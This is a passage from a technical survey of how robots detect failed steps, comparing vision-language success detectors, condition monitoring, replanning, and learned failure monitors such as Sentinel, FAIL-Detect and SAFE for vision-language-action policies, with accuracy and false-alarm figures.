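If one step in ten fails, a detector that recognizes 77% of failures and 77% of successes would catch about 8 of the 10 failures in 100 steps. It would also raise about 21 false alarms, so nearly three-quarters of its alarms would be wrong. In practice, the balance between missed failures and false alarms varies widely. Navasardyan and colleagues found that models tended to call unclear attempts successful, which leads to fewer false alarms but more missed failures. In their main test, Gemini detected 12 of 30 failures in recordings of household kitchen tasks, and in a later run it detected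 17 of the same 30.

RoboFAC, a detector built for robot failures, had the opposite fault. On one set it caught all 30 failures but also labelled 28 of 30 successes as failures. Its developers had reported 81% accuracy, but on data in which 80% of the attempts were failures, so always answering "failure" would have scored 80%.

All five specialized detectors did worse on average than the general models they were built from. Pacaud, Garcia Pinel and colleagues (2026) trained one of them, Guardian, to check both plans and completed steps from several camera views. It performed well on two datasets its developers had released, but on the other eleven it scored 0.60 and its parent model scored 0.64.

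| System | Tasks | Detection | False alarms | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner Monologue | Kitchen and tabletop tasks | Measured through task success | Cause needless retries | Waits for the skill to end |
| Code-as-Monitor | Stacking, pouring, picking up objects | Measured through task success | Not counted separately | Runs continuously during a step |
| AgentChord | Six two-armed and one-armed tasks | Measured through task success | Reduced by requiring several readings | A few readings |
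| ARMOR | Simulated tabletop and real warehouse recordings | 73–99% accuracy | Included in the accuracy figure | 8–11 seconds |
| FailBench detectors | 14 sets of recordings | Best balanced accuracy 0.77 | 28 of 30 successes in the worst example above | Judge finished attempts |

A majority vote of the best three detectors scored 0.78, only slightly better than the 0.76 of the best one alone, and took about three times as much computation. All three models used the same images, much as three of 3T's tests relied on one docking switch. Another kind of sensor might help more. For example, the robot's wrist sensor could quickly detect the water in the pan, which a camera may never show. Four of the 14 sources include force or sound recordings, but the benchmark does not use them.

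### What the instruction adds to the picture

Firby argued that only the layer that started a skill could interpret its signals. An empty gripper means success after the robot has put down a pan and failure when it should be carrying one. Newer systems follow the same principle. Code-as-Monitor separates the conditions that must hold during a step from those that must hold at its end, and AgentChord activates only the failure tests for the current move. The detectors in FailBench receive the instruction along with the recording.

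A monitor can also use task context to choose which part of an image to examine. Navasardyan and colleagues gave Gemini the task description and four frames, and asked it to draw a box around the area that would decide the outcome. Gemini then judged the same recording with the fixed camera views cropped to that box. Its score rose from 0.77 to 0.80. Cropping corrected 223 judgements but made 160 correct ones wrong, so the choice of area matters.

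An instruction in ordinary language is less exact than a success test. In one recording, a toy lay at the mouth of a drawer. The model's written reasoning raised but did not resolve the question of whether the toy was in the drawer or just at it, yet the model reported success. "Fill the pan" is similarly ambiguous if no one has specified a fill line.

The instruction may even bias a detector toward the wrong answer. In another recording, the robot dropped an apple before reaching the bowl, and every later frame showed the bowl empty. The model's reasoning still described the apple as clearly visible in the bowl, where the task required it to be. The model also counted a bolt as inserted when the robot had only carried it to the hole and turned it halfway. Navasardyan and colleagues found these cases by reviewing a small share of the errors, so the examples do not show how common the problem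 is. A simple safeguard would be to ask one model what is in the bowl without mentioning the task, and compare its answer with the instruction.

### Conditions that outlast a step

Some effects have to last beyond the step that produces them. For example, "pan contains water" has to stay true after the filling step ends. In a related simulated experiment, Huang and colleagues gave one version of their planner a verdict on the latest action and another version a list of all the sub-goals that were currently true. The second version did better on all eight tasks, with 50 runs per task. It finished stacking all the blocks in 26% of runs, compared with 10% for the first version, and put blocks in matching bowls in 82%, compared with 70%.

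The list helped because a robot can place one block correctly but knock over a tower it built earlier, and a report on the latest action would not include the collapse. Scripted software supplied the list in the experiment, so the result shows how useful the information is but not how well a robot could gather it.

Current systems do not guarantee this kind of protection. Code-as-Monitor writes new conditions for each sub-goal, so when the robot leaves the sink, the model has to recognize again that the pan must keep its water. In the bread example, the condition was easy to find because the instruction stated the danger, but "Heat some water" contains no such warning. A protection monitor would have been generated automatically from the plan's records.

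A designer could combine the two approaches by having the language model write each step's preconditions and effects, and having ordinary software work out how long each effect must last. But if the model left "pan contains water" out of the burner step's preconditions, the software would have no basis for protecting that condition.

Watching a condition for longer creates more chances for false alarms. If a vision-language model wrongly reports a spill in 2% of checks, and the robot runs a check once a second during a 20-second walk, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 33%, assuming the errors are independent. Requiring several alarms in a row reduces the risk, but it helps much less when the cause of the error persists, such as glare on the pan throughout the walk.

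### Replanning from every new image

The monitor could arguably be dropped altogether. A planner that looks at a fresh image and chooses the next step from scratch has no old plan to invalidate. If the pan has fallen, the image shows it on the floor, and the planner tells the robot to pick it up. Nobody has to write conditions for a monitor to check, which removes the risk of writing them incorrectly. Computing time ruled out constant replanning in 1972 but is less of an obstacle now. When one vision-language model both plans and judges the results, a separate check may only mean querying it twice about the same image.

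SayCan came close to this design because it rescored every skill before each step. Its poor results under disturbance are only partial evidence against the design, since its language model received no images and its prompt listed earlier steps as completed even if they had failed. A planner that receives images is better placed to detect a failure such as a dropped pan.

Huang and colleagues made a fairer comparison in a real tabletop experiment. They added random errors to a robot arm's movements and varied the information the planner received after each action.

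| Information after each action | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None; the planner had only an initial list of objects | 20% |
| Updated list of objects | 45% |
| Report of success or failure | 40% |
| Both | 90% |

An updated list of the objects in the scene helped, but the planner often failed to retry a misplaced block unless it also received a report of whether the action had succeeded. The test covered two tasks with ten runs each. A current vision-language planner might detect the misplaced block without that report, since an image contains much more information than a list of objects.

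Speed remains a limit too. In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, systems that consulted GPT-5 again after a failure or at the end of a sub-goal took longer than those that had prepared their responses in advance. Water keeps running out of a tilted pan while the planner computes its next step. Replanning more often would shorten the delay, but a spill during a fast movement still requires a response within a fraction of a second.

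A faster planner would still have to detect the relevant fact. If the camera cannot distinguish a full pan from an empty one, a robot that replans from its picture will light the burner under either. Some facts are not visible. A picture of a pan of water does not show whether the robot has already added salt, so a planner without a record of past steps might add it again.

The planner would also have to recognize that the fact matters. At the stove, the robot's camera shows a full pan on a burner, and the sensible next step is to turn the burner on. But the tap is still running behind the robot. Replanning ten times a second would produce the same step each time, since nothing in view suggests a problem. The robot needs a reason to look back at the sink. A language model might supply one by writing "the tap is off" as a condition of leaving the sink. The robot would then have to check that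 the water had stopped before it turned away, because a stuck handle can look closed.

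## Detecting failure inside learned robot skills, 2022–2026

When a tap handle sticks, a camera may not show it, but the skill that tried to turn the handle might have access to better evidence. Firby wanted skills to signal success or failure, and Gat wanted them to detect their own failures, but most learned skills do neither.

Many of these skills are vision-language-action models (VLAs), neural networks that take camera images, the robot's joint positions and an instruction such as "pick up the pan". A VLA outputs an action chunk, the motor commands for the next few moments. The robot carries out the first part of the chunk, takes new images and computes another. Engineers usually train the network on recordings of a person operating the robot by remote control. The network learns to reproduce the recorded movements, so it normally has no output that means "finished", "stuck" or "failed".

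A hand-written gripping routine can test whether its fingers have closed on something and send an event, but a vision-language-action model (VLA) that misses the pan just outputs another chunk of actions. In simulations described in *SAFE* (2025), two VLAs missed an object and went on to the placing movement with an empty gripper. *SAFE* reports that VLAs succeed on 80–90% of attempts at tasks from their training and 30–60% at new ones, so a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen would have many failures to detect.

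### Deciding that a skill is over

If the skill sends no event, another part of the robot must decide when to move on. The simplest method is to choose a new command at fixed intervals. *Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the company Physical Intelligence in which an upper model writes short commands, such as "pick up one piece of lettuce", and a VLA called π0 carries them out. The upper model runs again every second, or sooner if a user speaks. The researchers considered detecting when each command was complete, but found that the fixed interval worked well.

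This is enough when the images show everything that matters. Once the lettuce is in the gripper, the upper model can go on to the next command. But its inputs are only the current images and the user's request, with no record of earlier commands or elapsed time. A robot that has tugged at a stuck tap for a minute looks much like one that has just started, so the upper model has no basis for abandoning the command. Shi and colleagues suggest giving the upper model more information about how successfully the lower one completes each command.

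In Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), the upper model, a vision-language model called the orchestrator, splits a task into steps, sends each to a VLA, and decides when to start the next. The team tested two orchestrators on eight long tasks and sorted the failures by cause.

| Cause of failure | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or instruction | 25.5% | 9% |
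| Step ended too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| VLA did not complete the step | 13% | 9% |
| Total | 44.5% | 22% |

Bad timing caused less than a fifth of the failures with the better orchestrator. However, the table combines ending a step late, which mostly wastes time, with ending it early, which starts the next skill on a false assumption. The table also doesn't show how often the orchestrator detected that the VLA had failed. In a separate test at live speed, many models answered so slowly that the scene had changed by the time their answers arrived.

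Google DeepMind (2026) kept success detection in the upper model when it released Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 in April. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a July successor that follows continuous video. The successor placed 57.4% of video frames in the correct one of five progress bands. It was better at timing key events, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. A tap delivering six litres a minute adds about 100 ml in that time, which is acceptable for a large pan but not for a small cup.

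*Pixel* (2026) gives a general model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, written completion criteria for each skill. The model judges from recent images whether the skill is complete or the robot is stuck. This works like the success test in a reactive action package, but uses a vision-language model instead of a lookup in memory.

Engineers can also add the missing signal to the policy. *SurgeCount* (2026) describes a two-armed robot for counting surgical sponges. Its developers gave π0 an extra output that predicts whether the current step is complete, and trained this output on the same recordings used to teach the movements. A step ends after ten positive signals in a row. *RMBench* (2026), a benchmark for tasks that require memory, includes a similar classifier that needs eight positive signals in total. The difference matters in a long step, because a classifier that gives a false signal at random in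 2% of checks will accumulate eight in about 400 checks but will almost never give ten in a row.

*Let the Mind Conceive, Let the Hand Achieve* (2026) uses a separately trained evaluator, which estimates progress each time the policy proposes new movements. With the same VLA, π0.5, the average number of consecutive steps completed rose from 0.93 to 3.60. Each test began with one instruction for the whole sequence, but the policy had learned only single steps, so part of the gain probably comes from splitting up the instruction.

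Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a humanoid with three learned layers. The top layer interprets the scene and sets goals, the middle one computes joint positions 200 times a second, and the bottom one handles balance and contact 1,000 times a second. In a four-minute demonstration, the robot took 61 actions to unload and reload a dishwasher, with what Figure calls "implicit error recovery". Figure does not say which layer checks that an action has worked, or whether any layer makes a separate check.

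### Sentinel: comparing successive predictions

A policy's own outputs can show that it is failing. Suppose the policy predicts 16 commands at a time, and the robot carries out the first 8 before the policy predicts again. The last 8 commands of the old prediction and the first 8 of the new one cover the same moments, so they should be similar. If successive predictions take the robot to the left of a tap, then to the right, then to the left again, something is probably wrong.

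Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, built a monitor called Sentinel around this comparison. The policies they studied choose partly at random, so two chunks can differ by chance. Sentinel therefore samples many chunks at each prediction and computes a statistical distance, D, between the old and new samples over the shared moments. Its score is the running total:

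η = D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₙ

A total can reveal a slight jitter that continues for a long time as well as a single large change of direction.

The group set the alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of the final totals from successful runs in familiar conditions, using 50 runs for each simulated task and 10 for a real one. At most about 5% of later successes in the same conditions should then trigger an alarm. Ten runs are too few to guarantee this, because even with the threshold at the highest of ten totals, the next successful run has a 1-in-11 chance of exceeding it.

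A policy can also fail while its successive predictions agree, as when the robot steadily carries the pan to the wrong burner. Sentinel's second part sends a vision-language model the video, the task, the elapsed time and the time limit, and prompts it to judge whether the robot is making progress. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to reply. Agia and colleagues considered this acceptable because a lack of progress is rarely urgent, although a pan left under a running tap would be an exception.

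In simulated tests where the robot mostly failed in this steady way, the consistency score detected 44% of failures and the two parts together detected 93%. In 20 attempts to push a real chair, the combination detected all ten failures and raised one false alarm. These tests changed the size or position of objects but not the task, and each policy had learned only one task.

The group also tried three monitors that measured how unfamiliar the camera images were. When the size of a box changed, all three raised a false alarm on every run in which the robot closed it successfully.

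### FAIL-Detect: learning from successes alone

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, still used unfamiliarity as a sign of failure but tried to measure it better. Their method, FAIL-Detect, trains only on successful runs, because nobody can record every way a robot can fail. They compared nine scores, and two learned ones did best overall.

- logpZO trains a network to convert observations from successful runs into random noise with a bell-curve distribution. An unfamiliar observation tends to produce a result far from the center, and the squared distance from the center is the score.
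- RND, short for random network distillation, trains one network to copy the outputs of another that has fixed random weights. The copy is accurate on the observations and actions of successful runs and tends to be worse on unfamiliar ones. The size of the error is the score.

FAIL-Detect uses a threshold that changes during the task, since a reading that is normal while the gripper closes may be odd while the arm is moving. At each time *t*, the threshold is

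threshold(*t*) = μ(*t*) + h(*t*)

where μ(*t*) is the average score of successful runs at that time and h(*t*) is a margin. A statistical method called conformal prediction sets the margin so that a new successful run stays below the threshold throughout with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The guarantee requires the new run to come from the same conditions as the runs used to set the threshold.

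Balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots, but these figures are somewhat generous because the best score for each test was chosen afterwards. logpZO took about 0.04 seconds per step, while Sentinel's consistency score took 1.45 seconds with 256 samples.

The guarantee failed on the real robots when the group changed the conditions, either by crumpling a towel and putting an unfamiliar spatula beside it or by replacing a white or gray towel with a green one. With thresholds from familiar conditions, some scores flagged nearly every success as a failure. Thresholds based on successful runs in the new conditions worked better, but a household robot would then have to succeed several times in each new kitchen before its monitor was reliable. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues point out that many of the flagged successes were slow or jerky and could arguably count as failures,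 though probably not for someone who only wanted the towel folded.

### SAFE: reading the policy's internal features

A vision-language-action model (VLA) accepts instructions for many tasks, so it needs a monitor that works across many tasks. SAFE trains a small network to detect failure from a VLA's internal features, the last-layer values that the VLA converts into movements. In some simulated tests, features from failing runs of different tasks clustered together, which suggested that one monitor could recognize failure on tasks it had not been trained on.

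One version of *SAFE* computes

s(*t*) = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(eₜ))

where eₜ is the set of features at step *t*, g is the small trained network, and σ squeezes its output into a value between 0 and 1. Training raises the total for failed runs and lowers it for successful ones. The training data therefore has to include failures, but people only need to label each run as a whole. The calculation takes less than a millisecond. SAFE sets its threshold in the same way as FAIL-Detect, using successful runs of familiar tasks.

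The main measure was the chance that a failed run scores higher than a successful one, where guessing gives 50%. Across four simulated tests, SAFE's two versions averaged 81–82% on tasks used to train the monitor and 77–78% on unseen tasks. The best alternative averaged 74% on unseen tasks. On a real arm with 13 tasks, three of them unseen in each test, no method exceeded 64% on the unseen ones. SAFE's developers suggest that the real tasks were too varied for their failures to produce similar patterns inside the network.

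On unseen tasks, SAFE raised more false alarms than its setting allowed in three of five tests. Even if the limit held, it would apply to each skill separately, so the risk would accumulate over a long task. If each of the 61 actions in Figure's dishwasher demonstration had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the robot would have a 96% chance of at least one, and about three on average.

Several 2026 projects address weaknesses in these methods. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) measures how far the policy's internal features are from those in the training data and compares the overlapping parts of action chunks the policy has already produced, so it needs neither failure data nor repeated sampling. *SAFECAST* (2026) keeps SAFE's design but changes the runs used for training and for setting the threshold, to prepare the monitor for altered images and instructions.

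Other projects focus on timing. *FailureSpot* (2026) scores whether a monitor is right at each moment, not just by the end of a run, and tests the monitor on seven unseen tasks after training it on three. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) aims to predict a failure before it happens and identify its type. Knowing the type could help the upper layer choose a response, as Firby's eight end states did. The method's threshold is meant to limit missed early warnings as well as false alarms, so setting it requires failed runs with the time of failure marked.

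*Progress Probes* (2026) uses π0.5's internal features to estimate how much of the task is complete, and raises an alarm if progress differs from what is expected. This resembles the envelopes of the Phoenix firefighting project, but it measures progress with a simple linear formula learned only from demonstrations instead of a hand-built measure.

### Four duties from the 1990s

Of the duties that Firby set for skill groups, the three main detectors cover mostly the detection of failure.

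| Duty | Sentinel | FAIL-Detect | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect failure | Measured with altered objects and positions | Measured with altered conditions | Measured on seen and unseen tasks |
| Signal success | Not provided | Not provided | Not provided |
| Hold a safe state | Stops the robot; effect not measured | Not provided | Stops the task or calls a person; effect not measured |
| Time out | Gives the time limit to the vision-language model | Uses the experiment's limit | Uses the experiment's limit |

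The absence of an alarm does not signal success, because the robot may still be working. In two successful real-robot runs, SAFE's score stopped rising once the task was complete. That could be the basis for a success signal, but the SAFE paper did not test it as one. Google DeepMind measured success detection separately, in the upper model.

A plain timeout deserves more attention as a baseline for learned failure detectors. One of SAFE's simulators ends a run when the robot succeeds and otherwise lets it continue to a fixed limit, so every failed run is longer than the successful ones. A monitor that only counted elapsed time would have separated them perfectly. To prevent this, SAFE's developers compared all runs of a task at the same point in time. Firby's crude timeout eventually catches any skill that never signals success, so in those cases a learned detector helps only by raising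 the alarm sooner. It could also catch failures that a timeout would miss because the skill falsely signaled success.

Maintaining a safe state is the least tested duty. The robot in *SurgeCount* freezes its arms while the upper layer chooses the next step. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes a system that pauses pending commands after an abnormal result and sends the evidence to an upper model for review. Freezing is reasonable when the gripper holds a sponge, but with a pan under a running tap, the robot must actively maintain a safe state, as Firby required, because the sink would flood if the arm froze.

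Safety around people is a partial exception. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) says that the upper model can bring a robot to a safe stop if someone comes too close. Hansen and Xu report that the model halted a humanoid and resumed work once the area was clear. Stopping protects the person, but a robot that stops while carrying a full pan still needs a sensible way to deal with the pan.

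### One network for planning and acting

Much of this difficulty comes from the boundary between the layers, so engineers could try to remove that boundary. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes π0.5 as a single model that first predicts a step in words, such as "pick up the plate", and then predicts the movements for it. Shi and colleagues had suggested combining the two models in Hi Robot, which were already nearly identical in structure. Training one model to do both jobs could adapt the plan to what the skills can do, and nobody would have to design the signals between planner and skills.

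A single network can also respond to results without a separate detector. Gemini Robotics 1.5's VLA can write its next step in text before moving. In one example, after a humanoid packing a bag picked up a ball, the text changed to putting the ball in the bag. When a water bottle slipped from the right hand and landed near the left, the text changed to picking up the bottle with the left hand. According to *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, this implicit awareness of success removes the need for an explicit success detector. But the same network chooses the movement and judges the result, so a misreading that causes a bad grasp could also make the grasp look successful.

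So far, systems with a separate upper layer have done better on long tasks. In Google DeepMind's tests, the VLA alone reached progress scores of up to 44%, while the VLA with an orchestrator often came close to 80%. The orchestrator had an advantage in this comparison because it was a larger model and could search the web, which some of the tasks required. Shi and colleagues made a fairer comparison by giving a single VLA the same artificial training instructions as Hi Robot. The single VLA still handled partial instructions and corrections worse than the two-layer version.

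*Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026) tested π0.5 on altered versions of familiar simulated tasks. The policy completed 12.8% of the tasks alone and 44–53% when an upper model could revise the steps as the robot worked. All nine upper models produced a large gain. This is good evidence for adding an outer loop to existing policies, but a larger network trained for both jobs might also learn the same behaviour.

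Whether other software can read what passes between planning and action matters more for monitoring than the number of networks. π0.5 and Gemini's VLA still write out their next step, so a monitor can compare that step with a camera image. Helix 02 has separate layers, but its top layer passes goals down as latents, which are lists of numbers with no fixed meaning in words. *Physical AI* notes that geometric targets make verification easier, language makes correction easier, and latents let the layers train together. Latents can also improve performance. In one system the survey describes, success on tasks with moving objects rose from 48% to 75% when a slow model used latents to guide a fast one.

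Detectors such as SAFE use a network's internal features, so they can still work on a network with no readable steps. But a failure score doesn't identify which condition has failed, so it gives the robot little help in choosing a repair. The meaning of the features also varies between networks. SAFE's developers had to train separate detectors for two versions of the same VLA that had learned on different robots. By contrast, a written success test for filling a pan would still apply after an engineer replaced the policy.

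Readable steps also let a designer add checks unrelated to the current movement. When a robot's next step changes from "fill the pan" to "carry the pan to the stove", ordinary software can require it to check the tap before it leaves the sink. If that change appears only in the model's latents, someone first has to train a detector to recognize when the robot is about to leave.
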